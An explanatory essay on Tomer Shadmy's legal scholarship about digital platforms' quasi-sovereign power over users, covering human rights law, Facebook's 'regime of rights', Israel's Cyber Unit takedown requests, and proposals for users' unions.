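# Tomer Shadmy on human rights, corporate power and private governance of AI

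## Who is Tomer Shadmy, and what problem does the work address?

Tomer Shadmy is an Israeli legal scholar who studies the power of digital platforms over their users. Companies such as Facebook, Google and Amazon write rules for their users, enforce them largely through software, and settle the resulting disputes. Scholars call this private governance. A state with similar power over as many people would be constrained by a constitution, courts and human rights treaties, whereas a company is constrained mainly by private law, especially property and contract law. Since 2018, Shadmy has written about this difference, examining what kind of authority platforms have, how it affects their users' political freedom, and which legal structures might restrain it. Most of this work concerns platforms, but Shadmy also lists artificial intelligence as a research interest and co-wrote a 2024 paper on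 it with a computer scientist.

### Career

Shadmy earned a doctorate in law at Tel Aviv University, supported in 2013 by a scholarship from the Dan David Prize, an international award. According to the Dan David Prize's *Tomer Shadmy*, the project was titled *The Era of Responsibility* and studied human duties as a complement to human rights.

The later posts are harder to date because the institutional profiles are undated. A Hebrew conference page from the University of Haifa looks like the earliest. It describes Shadmy as a postdoctoral researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's Federmann center for cyber research and at the Institute for National Security Studies, a think tank in Tel Aviv, who was then teaching in Tel Aviv, Herzliya and Turin. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Tomer Shadmy* lists the Turin post as a past one, along with research fellowships at Harvard Law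 School's Program on Corporate Governance and at Sciences Po, the Paris university of political and social science. That profile still names the Interdisciplinary Center in Herzliya, which became Reichman University in 2021, so it probably dates from that year or before. Lawfare's *Tomer Shadmy*, a contributor's biography on an American site about law and national security, lists the same posts. A second, apparently newer version of the Federmann profile leaves out the think tank and adds a fellowship at the Hebrew University's School of Computer Science and Engineering.

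Throughout these moves, Shadmy taught law and ethics to computer scientists. That teaching, and the time at a programme on corporate governance, arguably influenced Shadmy's work. Shadmy treats software design as a way of making rules, and the main reform in the later work would change how companies make decisions.

### The recurring question

According to the older Federmann Cyber Security Center profile, Shadmy studies how data-based technologies unsettle or change "basic legal and civic concepts and institutions", or require them to change. The profile adds that Shadmy is interested in both how to regulate new technologies and how those technologies regulate us. The Haifa page describes the research in nearly the same way and gives artificial intelligence as an example of these technologies.

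Shadmy suspects that legal concepts themselves shift. This is a stronger claim than the familiar complaint that law lags behind technology, which assumes that the concepts are sound and only need to be applied to new facts. The abstract of the Facebook article, *The New Social Contract* (Shadmy, 2018), argues that terms of service, moderation policies and algorithms together form new regulatory systems that alter basic legal concepts as well as what users can and cannot do. The concept in question is the idea of a right in that article and public authority in *Power to the Users* (2023).

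In the later abstract, Shadmy also distinguishes the work from most writing on digital rights, meaning human rights as they apply online and newer claims specific to digital life. Shadmy finds that writers in this field tend to address rights such as privacy and freedom of expression one at a time, and write less about the political authority that platforms are acquiring. A user could win both a privacy case and a free speech case against a platform and still be subject to rules that the company wrote alone and can change on its own.

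### Why human rights duties fall mainly on states

International human rights law consists of treaties and customs, and the parties to the treaties are almost all states. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 is typical. Each state that joins it undertakes to respect the listed rights and to ensure them to everyone within its territory and jurisdiction. The treaties address states partly because the drafters, writing after the Second World War, had governments in mind as the bodies that jail, censor and kill, and partly because a treaty binds those who consent to it and a company cannot sign one.

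Lawyers usually divide a state's human rights obligations into duties to respect, protect and fulfil. To respect freedom of expression, a state must not arrest a blogger for criticising a minister. To protect it, the state must act against private people who threaten the blogger into silence. To fulfil it, the state must build whatever the right needs to be usable, such as working courts. In *Power to the Users*, Shadmy argues in the same terms that a reform of platforms could help to respect, protect and fulfil users' political rights, though no human rights treaty directly imposes those obligations on platforms.

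The Covenant therefore applies to companies mostly indirectly, through the second verb. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, explained in a 2004 general comment that the treaty does not bind private parties under international law, but that a state can violate it by failing to protect people from private abuse. If a platform deletes a lawful political post, the user has no complaint under the Covenant against the platform, only a possible complaint against a state for failing to regulate it. It may also be unclear which state that is, because the user's own government may have little leverage over a company in California, while the government that can regulate the company owes its duties mainly to people within its own jurisdiction.

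### The public/private divide

Domestic law draws a similar line, known as the public/private divide. Constitutional rights restrain public bodies, while private parties deal with each other through contract, property and statute. The divide is sharpest in the United States, where the First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, so someone whom Facebook bans has no First Amendment claim against the company. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), holding that the First Amendment still applied in a town owned by a shipbuilding company, which therefore could not punish a woman for handing out religious literature on its pavement. A federal appeals court declined to treat YouTube in the same way in 2020. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court went further in the companies' favour and reasoned that a platform exercises its own freedom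 of speech when it selects and arranges what users post. Critics want platforms to bear constitutional duties, but this reasoning treats them as holders of constitutional rights.

European courts give constitutional rights more influence over private dealings. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 1958 that civil judges must interpret private law in light of basic rights. In 2021, after users sued Facebook over deleted posts, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the company may set stricter rules on speech than the criminal law does, but must tell users about a deletion and give them a chance to respond. The company is still treated as a private party, but it must exercise its contractual powers with more care.

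*Private Authority, Public powers*, an undated conference abstract by Shadmy, describes the American tradition as guarding the private sphere against government. It attributes the European reluctance to classify platforms as public bodies more to guarding the public sphere against private interests. Declaring Facebook a public authority would bind it, but would also recognise it as entitled to decide what is good for the public, and a company that answers to its shareholders is not entitled to do that. Shadmy considers both positions well justified but objects to their combined result, an impasse in which large data-driven companies go on acting as political authorities under few restrictions. Shadmy proposes users' unions, an idea borrowed from labour law, which gives workers an organised voice against an employer without treating the employer as a government.

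The restrictions on platforms now vary with where the user lives. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to give reasons when they remove content, hear complaints, and take users' fundamental rights into account when they enforce their terms. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services pose to those rights. Because the Act is ordinary legislation that binds private companies, it partly gets around the impasse in Europe. However, it gives users no say in writing the rules, which is the gap that concerns Shadmy most.

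### Rights and the duties behind them

A right normally implies that somebody else must do something or refrain from doing it. The American law professor Wesley Hohfeld gave the standard analysis in 1913. A right in the strict sense is a claim, and A has a claim against B that B do something exactly when B owes A a duty to do it. If A lends B a hundred dollars, A's right to repayment and B's duty to repay are the same relation, so A would have no right to repayment if B had no duty to repay.

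In everyday speech, people also use the word "right" loosely for liberties, powers and immunities, which Hohfeld distinguished. A liberty is only the absence of a duty to refrain. For example, anyone may sit on a park bench, but nobody has to keep a place free for them. A power is the ability to change someone's legal position, as an employer does by dismissing a worker. An immunity is protection against such a change. Much of constitutional law consists of immunities, because a bill of rights lists things that the legislature has no power to do.

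In Hohfeld's terms, a typical platform's terms of service give the user a liberty to post and reserve to the company a power to change the terms or close the account. The user gets few claims in return and hardly any immunity. Shadmy contends that the rights Facebook creates generate no duties, and that the platform is neither accountable to them nor limited by them. On Hohfeld's strict definition, such rights would not be claims at all. The contention can only be about rights that Facebook itself confers through its design and rhetoric, since users do hold enforceable claims under outside law, such as consumer and data protection law. Shadmy's interest in duties goes back to the doctoral project and returns in a 2021 chapter on responsibility as a form of global governance.

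### What the UN asks of companies

Human rights treaties bind only states, and governments have tried for decades to close the gap this leaves around corporate power. In 2003, a UN expert body approved draft norms that would have placed human rights obligations directly on companies. Business groups and many governments objected, and in 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that the draft had no legal standing. The political scientist John Ruggie then developed a more modest scheme, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011.

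The Guiding Principles have three parts. States have a duty to protect people against abuse by businesses. Businesses have a responsibility to respect human rights, so they should avoid causing or contributing to harm and try to prevent harm directly linked to their products or business relationships. People who suffer harm should have access to a remedy, through the courts or a company's own complaints procedure. In practice, a business meets its responsibility through a routine called due diligence. It should publish a policy, find out how its activities affect people's rights, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked, and report on it. For example, before launching in a country close to civil war, a social network should ask how its ranking system might spread incitement and whether it employs enough moderators who read the local languages.

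The principles deliberately assign states a "duty" and companies a "responsibility". They create no new legal obligations, so a company that ignores them breaks no treaty, and the people affected gain no claim in Hohfeld's sense. A company can adopt the principles voluntarily, as Facebook did in a corporate policy of March 2021, but it can also abandon them if no statute requires it to follow them.

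Even so, critics of platforms now commonly appeal to human rights. Tech Policy Press' *The Promise and Perils of Human Rights for Governing Digital Platforms* describes how policymakers, civil society groups, UN agencies and academics increasingly apply human rights standards to a domain that until recently looked private. However, Yuval Shany, a professor of international law at the Hebrew University, writes of a "problem of fit" between human rights law and the digital world. His *Big Tech Companies’ Obligations under International Human Rights Law* (2025) critically evaluates three attempts to solve this problem by extending the law to large technology companies.

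Shadmy takes a different approach within the same circle of researchers. *Tomer Shadmy*, an undated profile from the Hebrew University research project Three Generations of Digital Human Rights, describes a study of how digital rights might come about without human rights law. The study considers technological design, private ordering (rules that parties make for themselves, chiefly by contract), corporate governance, investment practices and ethical mechanisms. It examines their drawbacks as well as their uses, which is prudent because platforms acquired their power through several of them.

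### Main publications

Four works mark the course of the research. The dates of the last three come from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's research portal.

- August 2018: *The New Social Contract: Facebook's Community and Our Rights*, for volume 37 (2019) of the *Boston University International Law Journal*.
- July 2021: *The Emergence of Responsibility as a Global Scheme of Governance*, a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook on Responsibility in International Relations*.
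- November 2023: *Power to the Users*, in the journal *Law and Ethics of Human Rights*.
- March 2024: *Reimagining Decentralized AI*, with the computer scientist Katrina Ligett, in the proceedings of the Symposium on Computer Science and Law.

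## How do platforms govern their users, in Shadmy's account?

In 2018 Shadmy examined what happens to the idea of a right on Facebook. By 2023 Shadmy was writing about the political authority of large platforms in general. In both accounts, platforms govern users through buttons, default settings and ranking formulas as well as written rules.

### Facebook's regime of rights

In *The New Social Contract*, Shadmy analyses Facebook's design, technology and rhetoric and concludes that the company has created a new regime of rights. These rights protect the freedom to feel instead of the freedom to choose. They create no duties and do not limit the platform. They also work through code instead of the discourse and interpretation on which traditional rights rely.

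Classic political rights mostly protect choices, such as whom to vote for, which faith to follow or what to publish. A right to feel protects an emotion or its display, and a person can enjoy it without deciding anything. Shadmy's abstract names no particular features of Facebook, but other writers have described some that fit this contrast. In 2016 Facebook added a row of emoji called Reactions to its "like" button. Wisniewski and colleagues (2020) found that users came to like Reactions after the launch, but that the design gave them no way to express conflicting emotions. The sociologist Jenny Davis was more critical, arguing in *Facebook Reactions and the Happiness Paradigm* (2016) that ready-made emotions do not increase users' autonomy and give Facebook more control over how sentiment forms.

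Facebook's tool for disputes between users is perhaps a better fit. *Dispute Systems Design* (2018), a book review in the *Harvard Law Review*, says the tool lets users tell each other how an offensive post makes them feel and what they would like the other person to do. The complaint is that the post hurt someone, rather than that it was false and damaging, as in a libel case, and the users work it out between themselves.

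These features show that Facebook invites feelings and builds procedures around them. Users also choose their friends, groups and privacy settings, though only from options Facebook wrote, so the features do not show that feeling has replaced choosing.

The evidence on rhetoric is easier to find. Until 2018 Facebook called its terms a "Statement of Rights and Responsibilities". *A constitution for social media* (2018), from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, presents Edoardo Celeste's comparison of those terms with several bills of rights for social media users. Celeste thinks Facebook adopted a constitutional tone on purpose. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, once called it "more like a government than a traditional company". Banks quotes this remark when discussing the company's responsibility towards the countries where it operates.

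A court applying freedom of expression must explain what the phrase means in the case before it, and the losing side can argue that the judges misread it. A filter estimates how likely a post is to break a rule and acts when the estimate passes a threshold, which the company can change without telling anyone. In *Speech Contestation by Design*, Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) argue that a space where society negotiates the limits of free speech is "lost in translation" when AI systems replace law in this way.

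Shadmy's contrast is too sharp as a description of Facebook today. The company's Community Standards are written in prose, and human moderators interpret them. Since 2021 the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review some of its moderation decisions, has also published reasoned rulings that draw on human rights law. So people do interpret the rules, but mostly within institutions that the company created, and software handles far more posts than people do.

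### Can there be a right without a duty?

Rights that generate no duties are not claims in Hohfeld's sense, and the main modern theories would not count them as rights either. H. L. A. Hart held that to have a right is to control another person's duty, with the power to enforce or waive it. Joseph Raz held that a person has a right when some interest of theirs is important enough to put others under a duty. A user's feelings might be such an interest, but under Raz's theory they would give the user a right only if Facebook owed the user something because of them.

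In a 1970 essay, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined Nowheresville, a world very like ours except that hardly anyone has rights. People there may treat one another well, but someone treated badly cannot complain of being wronged, because nobody owed them anything. A Facebook user whose deleted post is restored after an appeal is in much the same position if the company was free to leave it deleted. Feinberg also accepted a looser "manifesto" sense of "right", for serious needs that no identifiable person yet has a duty to meet. That sense suits a declaration of a right to food in a very poor country better than it suits Facebook, where the company that wrote the terms is the obvious bearer of the duty.

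So these are not rights in the strict sense, which Shadmy could accept. The thesis is that platforms transform legal concepts, and a word's meaning can change by losing the part that made it useful. If people learn from daily practice that a right is something a company grants, displays and withdraws, they may come to expect less of rights elsewhere. Whether this has happened is an empirical question, but Shadmy also writes that users seem mostly unaware that the platform adds a legal and normative layer to their relations. People can absorb habits without noticing them, but if they do not see Facebook's features as rights, it is less clear that the features change what they think a right is.

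Since 2018, Facebook has also come under some outside legal duties, including the Digital Services Act's requirement to give reasons for removals. The company has bound itself to carry out the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts. Shadmy's claim that users' rights never limit the platform is therefore weaker now than when it was made.

### From Facebook to platforms in general

Shadmy draws conclusions about "digital platforms" from an analysis of one company, but some of the argument generalises easily. In *The New Social Contracts*, Woods observes that platforms' terms of service determine speech rights, privacy rights and much more, and traces this to an American model of internet governance that relied on private ordering from the start. In *A Contractual Approach to Social Media Governance*, Mills (2024) examines the terms, community guidelines and data policies of three major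 platforms, including Facebook, and finds enough in common to propose the same contractual duties for all.

The freedom to feel is harder to extend beyond Facebook, which built its product around friends, reactions and the language of community. Amazon governs its sellers through rankings, fees and suspensions, and the freedom to feel has little bearing on a seller who loses an account. A study of one company can show that a platform is able to reshape what a right means, but showing that Google or Amazon reshapes rights in the same way would take a similar study of each. Shadmy's later work names all three companies, but it is less open to this objection because it rests on a broader claim about how they make and enforce rules.

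### Three layers of norms

In the slides for *Private Authority, Public powers*, Shadmy divides a platform's internal government into three layers of norms: terms of service, user interfaces and algorithmic regulation.

Terms of service come closest to legislation. They set out in writing what users may do and the consequences of breaking the rules, and they bind because the user has clicked to accept them. A user interface governs through the actions it makes available. If a site has a share button but no button for asking the author a question, people will share more and ask less, even though no rule requires it. Algorithmic regulation covers the software that ranks, recommends, demotes and removes. It can treat every user differently and change overnight, and the people it affects usually cannot inspect it.

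Algorithmic regulation can be compared with traffic controls. Drivers can break a speed limit and then contest it in court, while a speed bump slows everyone and leaves nothing to contest. Algorithmic regulation would be like a road whose surface changed for each driver, based on a record that only the road's owner could read.

In an invented example, a nurse posts a photograph of an overcrowded emergency ward on Facebook, with a caption blaming the health minister. The nurse has already agreed, in the terms of service, to rules on privacy and graphic images and to Facebook's power to apply them. The interface offers readers an angry-face reaction, a share button and a list of reasons for reporting the post. It has no button for a colleague who thinks the photograph is fair but the caption is wrong.

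Facebook's algorithm then uses these reactions to determine how widely to show the post. Cho (2022), in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*, recounts that when the company introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a "like". At that weight, twenty angry faces would count for as much as a hundred likes on a calm reply from the ministry. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry face to zero, after which the same post would have reached fewer people. The nurse had no part in either decision and would notice only that some posts do better than others. If a classifier also mistook a bandage for gore, it could demote the photograph without any employee looking at it.

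The layers therefore have to be studied together. A lawyer who read only the terms would not learn how much weight an angry-face reaction carries, which may have mattered more to the nurse than any written rule. The nurse's legal remedies also weaken from one layer to the next. In the European Union, Facebook must give reasons if it demotes a post for breaking its rules, but it owes the nurse no explanation if it demotes the post because its software predicts that few people will be interested.

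### Quasi-sovereign power and political freedom

Shadmy argues in *Decoding Platform Authority* that platforms develop and use legislative and enforcement mechanisms, so they should not be described only as businesses with great economic power. In *Power to the Users*, Shadmy calls their power quasi-sovereign. Platforms turn economic, social and technological power into political power and use private law to legitimize it. Property law lets a company decide who may use its servers and on what conditions, and contract law turns those conditions into obligations that the user has formally accepted.

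A sovereign recognises no higher authority over its territory and can back its commands with force. Facebook is only quasi-sovereign because it has no territory or prisons, and governments can fine, regulate or block it. Its power still resembles a state's in that one body writes the rules, applies them and hears appeals, for a population larger than any country's. Similar descriptions are common in legal scholarship. Monteiro (2026), for example, adopts the phrase "new governors" for the few who decide what users around the world may post and how far it spreads, and adds that most people, whatever their politics, think this is too much power.

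Shadmy's slides list "Arbitrary Tyrannical Rule" first among the risks to political freedom. The phrase recalls the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which people are unfree when somebody else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave who has a kind master. On this view, a platform threatens freedom even when it moderates well, because its users depend on its goodwill. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. Users disagreed about the change, but nobody outside the company could have stopped it.

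The slides next list users' political rights, the design of the public sphere and the instrumental values of democracy. The public sphere is the shared space where citizens learn about and debate common affairs. If one company's ranking formula determines which arguments most people see, it can alter public debate without deleting any posts, so protecting each user's freedom to post does not solve the problem. *Power to the Users* therefore covers the political freedom of communities as well as individuals.

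### Can users simply leave?

A critic can reply that nobody has to use Facebook. Kao, in *Law in Platform Society*, states this objection in the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's terms: owners may run their property as they like, users accept the rules voluntarily, and being able to choose another platform is enough to protect users' liberty. A platform can at most stop serving people who reject its rules, while a state can jail them.

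Kao answers that the exit is often illusory because of network effects. People value a social network for the others already on it, so anyone who leaves alone loses the contacts, customers or audience who stay. Steinsson argues in *Institutional Change on Digital Platforms* that a young platform is highly sensitive to its users, who can shape its institutions by threatening revolt. In his account, users lose bargaining power as the network grows and becomes more central.

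People do sometimes leave platforms in large numbers. Millions joined Bluesky, a rival to X (formerly Twitter), in the weeks after the American election of November 2024. Leaving is probably easier for someone who reads short public posts than for a shopkeeper whose customers are all on Facebook. But even easy exit would solve only half of the problem Shadmy describes, because a citizen who deletes every account still lives among voters whose news a platform has ranked.

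Mills also disputes the comparison with government, arguing that scholars have relied on it too heavily and that political deadlock and constitutional limits have blocked the reforms that follow from it. Mills would have courts treat the user's agreement as a long-term relationship and read into it duties of fairness and diligence. Shadmy sees contract mainly as the source of the platform's authority, whereas Mills sees it as a neglected way to restrain that authority. A court could do as Mills suggests without first deciding how far Facebook resembles a government, but it would police how the company applies its rules and leave the company to write them.

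### When a state uses the platform's rules

Platforms and states worked together in *Adalah v. Cyber Unit*, an Israeli case, although comparing platforms with sovereigns can suggest that the two are rivals. Shadmy and Shany (2021) analysed the judgment in *Protection Gaps in Public Law Governing Cyberspace*, days after the court gave it.

Israeli statutes let judges order platforms to remove some kinds of illegal content, including gambling, drug dealing, child sexual abuse material and the activity of terrorist organisations. The statutes did not cover incitement to violence or hate speech in general, and a bill to extend them failed in 2018. The Cyber Unit of the State Attorney's Office therefore used what it called a voluntary track. Security agencies brought posts to the unit, which judged whether they were illegal and then asked the platform to remove them, usually without a court or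 the post's author knowing. The platforms accepted about 90% of the requests. Facebook received 87% of the requests and Twitter 8%. In 2018, 99% of requests concerned terrorism and incitement to violence.

Two Israeli organisations, Adalah and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, asked the High Court of Justice to stop the practice. They argued that the unit had no statutory authority for it and was deciding what counted as a crime without giving the people affected a hearing.

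In *Adalah Legal Center for Arab Minority Rights in Israel v. State Attorney's Office* (2021), Israel's High Court of Justice denied the petition but rejected the state's main defence, that it was only reporting posts as any user could. Justice Hanan Melcer wrote in the leading opinion that a government agency deals with the platforms repeatedly and can act against them in other ways, so its requests are governmental acts and need legal authority. He found that authority in the government's residual power, a general power to act where no other body has responsibility. Residual power cannot justify infringing basic rights, so the outcome depended on whether the petitioners had shown an infringement. Melcer held that they had not, because they had not proved harm to any particular speaker, the posts' authors might have been bots or people abroad, and the platforms, which were not parties to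 the case, might have made their own decisions.

Shadmy and Shany find each of these reasons weak. Users learn that a post broke Facebook's rules but not that a prosecutor asked for its removal. Shadmy and Shany call this arrangement an "invisible handshake", which hides the evidence that the court wanted. They also argue that a person usually wrote the messages that bots spread, and that anonymous speech deserves protection too. In support, they observed that AI generated hardly any new social media content, which was fair in 2021 but is now out of date. Their argument for protecting anonymous human authors does not depend on that observation.

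Shadmy and Shany note that some of the people who wrote the posts presumably live in the occupied territories, where Israel has human rights obligations on mainstream readings of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. If foreigners abroad wrote the posts, they add, it is unclear what authority an Israeli prosecutor has over them. They also doubt that the platforms were free to refuse. Israel has no equivalent of Section 230, the American statute that shields platforms from most liability for users' posts, so ignoring a prosecutor's letter could expose a company to a lawsuit or even criminal charges. Even if the companies chose freely, they argue, a state with a duty to protect rights should not ask them to infringe those rights.

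The court had also counted the Oversight Board as a remedy for users. Shadmy and Shany reply that the board hears a small number of borderline cases, while platforms remove content from millions of users. A user who does not know about the prosecutor's request also cannot ask the board to consider it.

A year later, Daphne Keller (2022), a former Google lawyer who had handled earlier requests of this kind, largely agreed in *When Platforms Do the State's Bidding, Who Is Accountable*. She credits the phrase "invisible handshake" to a 2003 article by Michael Birnhack and Niva Elkin-Koren. She thinks the unit's requests clearly suppressed lawful speech. The unit sent 19,606 reports in 2019, each of which might list tens or hundreds of items. Assuming ten items per report and a refusal rate of 10%, Keller calculates that platforms refused to remove roughly 20,000 items that year, presumably because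 they thought them legal. The total depends on the assumed ten items, but with only one item per report it would still be close to 2,000.

The refusals and the 90% acceptance rate don't show whether the state coerced the platforms. Companies might accept most requests because they fear prosecutors, because the unit picks clear violations, or because nobody checks the requests closely. Keller thinks coercion is the wrong question. Governments had already pressed platforms to write stricter terms, and a company that cares little about a post will delete it without feeling coerced. Either way, the person who wrote the post loses it and has hardly anyone to sue. The court suggested suing the platform, but Keller reports that in the United States none of the dozens of suits to restore deleted speech had succeeded.

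Keller also states the government's case more sympathetically than Shadmy and Shany do, noting that courts could hardly review hundreds of thousands of items a year and that some of the posts may incite murder. Melcer too treated the voluntary track as a stopgap, and recommended legislation, better records and outside supervision. The problem of proof has since arisen in American law, in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). The Supreme Court held that users who blamed federal officials for platforms' moderation decisions lacked standing, because they could not trace particular removals to official pressure.

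Facebook's procedure helps explain why government involvement in removals is hard to trace. In a statement about Israel and Palestine, Facebook (2019) said that it removes content that breaks its Community Standards, whether users, NGOs or governments report it, and carries out a legal review only if the content does not break those standards. A government request can therefore lead to removal under Facebook's rules without anyone deciding whether the post was illegal.

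Later leaks suggest that the practice has continued. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta whistleblowers reveal alleged Israeli-led censorship global campaign targeting pro-Palestinian speech*, documents given to Drop Site News show that 95% of Israel's requests fell under Meta's categories for terrorism or for violence and incitement, and that Meta removed more than 90,000 posts. In June 2026, The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* described requests made during the war with Iran. According to the summary in Media Bias/Fact Check's *Media News Daily* (2026), they covered posts mourning Iranian leaders, analysis favourable to Tehran and pictures of missile damage inside Israel. Meta replied that it reviews all content under its existing policies, whoever reports it.

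Meta's reply may well be true, but it does not answer Shadmy and Shany's objection, because the policies are Meta's own and the people who wrote the posts do not know who complained. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told The Intercept that the requests suggest Israel does not expect Meta to review them very carefully, and that platforms have always been more responsive to powerful governments. On that view, a government with good access to a platform can use the quasi-sovereign power Shadmy describes to do what its own legislature has not authorised, so that power does not always compete with the state's.

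## What remedies does Shadmy propose for platform power and misinformation?

The abstract of *Power to the Users* proposes users' unions as the way out of a "theoretical trap" that blocks existing attempts to protect political freedom from platforms. Platforms use private law to justify power that works like a state's, but Shadmy thinks declaring them public bodies would fail as a remedy.

### The theoretical trap

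If the law keeps treating Facebook as an ordinary company, Facebook has to meet its obligations to users under contract, consumer and data protection law, but little else limits its power to make rules. A court that declared Facebook a public body would confirm the American fear of government interference if it sat in the United States, or the European fear of private influence if it sat in Europe.

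If Facebook were treated as a public body in the United States, the First Amendment would bind it as it binds a city council. A council may not punish most hate speech or most false statements about vaccines, so Facebook could no longer remove them. Judges would in effect run a private company's forum. Monteiro (2026), in *Platform Federalism*, raises a similar objection to laws that would require platforms to be neutral between viewpoints, arguing that social media cannot work without content moderation.

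European constitutions allow public authorities to restrict speech when the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as public safety. If Facebook were treated as a public authority, it could claim the same latitude and weigh free expression against safety as a parliament does, though nobody elected it. Critics already accuse "digital constitutionalism", the scholarship that applies constitutional ideas to platforms, of making company rule look legitimate while changing little. Meta's Oversight Board, which resembles a court, illustrates their concern. As Monteiro points out, it has no authority over ranking or design, and Meta decides how far to apply its rulings to similar cases.

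Half of Shadmy's remedy is ordinary regulation such as the Digital Services Act, which the trap does not rule out. The other half is meant to give users a say in what the rules should be.

### What Shadmy takes from labour law

A factory owner in 1900 set the hours, fined latecomers and dismissed troublemakers. A worker could leave, but the next factory was usually much the same. Legislatures eventually limited the owner's power without declaring the factory a public authority. They set minimum standards for pay, hours and safety, and protected workers who organised. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires an employer to bargain with a union that most of the workers have chosen, but leaves the terms to the two sides.

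Shadmy proposes two kinds of remedy. The first is protective law on subjects such as data protection, antitrust and privacy. The second is legislation that requires platforms to provide tools for users to organise and gives users' unions a voice in corporate decisions.

The analogy addresses both sides of the impasse. The state would not write rules on speech, which should ease the American worry. The platform would negotiate openly as a business with its own interests, which addresses the European worry about having to accept it as a guardian of the public good.

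Shadmy's slides add a reason that has little to do with bargaining power. They quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who in a 1933 dissent linked liberty to "participation by the many in the responsibilities and determinations of business". On this view, people who help to run the institutions around them become better at governing themselves. Workplace studies provide some evidence for this, as they associate union membership with higher voter turnout. However, labour unions also strengthen democracy by raising workers' incomes, which a union of Facebook users would not do.

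The organising tools matter because users are harder to organise than workers. Factory workers meet at work, whereas most users of a platform are strangers to one another and only the company has a full list of them. Before a union election, American employers must give the union their workers' contact details. A platform that did the same would violate the privacy that Shadmy's first channel is meant to protect, so it would probably have to forward a user union's messages itself.

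Shadmy's abstract places the union's voice "within platforms' corporate governance", which could mean a right to be consulted, seats on the board or a veto over some decisions. Board seats alone might achieve little, because many platforms are Delaware corporations whose directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, a director elected by users would learn a lot about the company but would probably be outvoted on contested decisions.

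### An illustration: changing a ranking algorithm

In this invented example, a platform plans to rank posts by how many comments it expects them to attract. In its tests, people stayed on the site longer under this ranking. The company would not delete any posts or change its terms of service, and most users would notice only that they see more arguments.

Protective law would apply to part of this plan. Data protection law might stop the company from using some personal data to predict who will comment. The Digital Services Act would require a very large platform to assess the risks, describe its main ranking criteria and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Antitrust law might make it easier for users to switch to a rival. None of these rules would give users a say in whether comments are a good measure of what people should see.

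A users' union would hear of the plan before launch and ask for the test results. It would then use the organising tools to consult its members. Most might like livelier discussion, but patients' groups might report that arguments about vaccines are pushing out practical advice. The union's representatives could propose that the platform ignore comments when ranking health posts, and the company might agree, offer a trial in one country or refuse.

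If the union had only a right to be consulted, the company could reject its objections and make the change anyway. A veto would let the union stop the change, but would also give its leaders power over what everyone else sees. The choice between consultation and a veto therefore matters more than whether a union exists.

### Garden's platform unions

In *Platform Unions* (2024), Charlotte Garden, a labour law professor at the University of Minnesota, works out many of these choices in more detail. She starts from the same analogy and argues that the problems are collective. One person's privacy depends partly on their friends' settings, as Facebook users learned when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested people's data through their contacts. An individual user also has almost no leverage over a platform, although users together are enormously valuable to it.

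Economic theory supports part of this argument. Cong and Mayer, in *Antitrust Regulation and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms*, model users who ignore how their data affects other users, market concentration and a platform's incentive to invest. As a result, platforms collect too much data or too little. A user union could take those effects into account because it would act for many users at once.

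Garden's union would negotiate a contract with the platform from outside, as an American labour union does, whereas Shadmy would make the union part of the company's own decision-making. The bargaining would cover important decisions about privacy and content moderation. Under a strong version of the law, a platform could not carry out those decisions until bargaining ended. Platforms would also have to supply information. An American employer that says it cannot afford a pay rise must show the union its accounts, and a platform might similarly have to disclose how a system works, with confidentiality orders to protect trade secrets.

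Monteiro doubts that a contract can keep up with platform policies, which change often and sometimes in response to a sudden event. Whoever interprets a policy also holds much of the power, so a union that negotiated a good definition of harassment would still have to watch how the company applied it. Ranking is even harder to cover in a contract, because large platforms continually test changes to it. A union could realistically bargain over the ranking's purpose and over changes above an agreed size, but not over every adjustment.

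Monteiro would therefore let users govern directly. Under "platform federalism", communities such as Facebook Groups or Reddit's forums would have primary authority over their content rules, ranking and design. The company would keep specified powers over matters that communities handle badly, including child sexual abuse material and coordinated manipulation. In the example above, a patients' group could decide whether comments should count. The scheme suits Reddit better than TikTok, where most people watch a personal feed and belong to no community.

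All these proposals face a First Amendment obstacle in the United States. Garden deliberately sets the amendment aside, but concedes that objections based on it would have a good chance before the current Supreme Court and that platform unions are not politically feasible today. Since *Moody v. NetChoice*, a company could argue that a union's veto over moderation interferes with its own speech. Monteiro would avoid a direct mandate by offering immunity from liability for users' posts only to platforms that share power, but a company that valued control more than immunity could refuse. Shadmy's plan would meet the same First Amendment objection in American courts, at least if it gave the union a veto. A right to information and consultation would be easier to defend but would change less.

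### Who would represent billions of users?

The American Postal Workers Union represents about 200,000 people. Facebook had 196 million daily users in the United States and Canada alone in early 2022, according to figures that Garden cites. Facebook's users have no shared workplace, and many would not think they have a common interest.

Facebook has already tried mass voting on some policy decisions, but Frazier (2024) argues in *Imagining a Roadmap to User-Led Governance of Meta* that the company was never democratic because it always acted as sovereign. The voting rules support this view, since a result bound Facebook only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 of roughly a billion users voted, and Facebook went ahead with a set of changes that included ending the votes, even though nearly nine in ten voters opposed them.

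Garden would remove the turnout hurdle by making representation the default, or preferably compulsory. Every few years, users would choose which union represented them, but not whether to have one. Local and interest-based groups would sit beneath a national organisation and pass views up and down. Alternatively, several unions could share the bargaining so that users who disagreed could each have a representative, though the platform might then play the unions off against each other.

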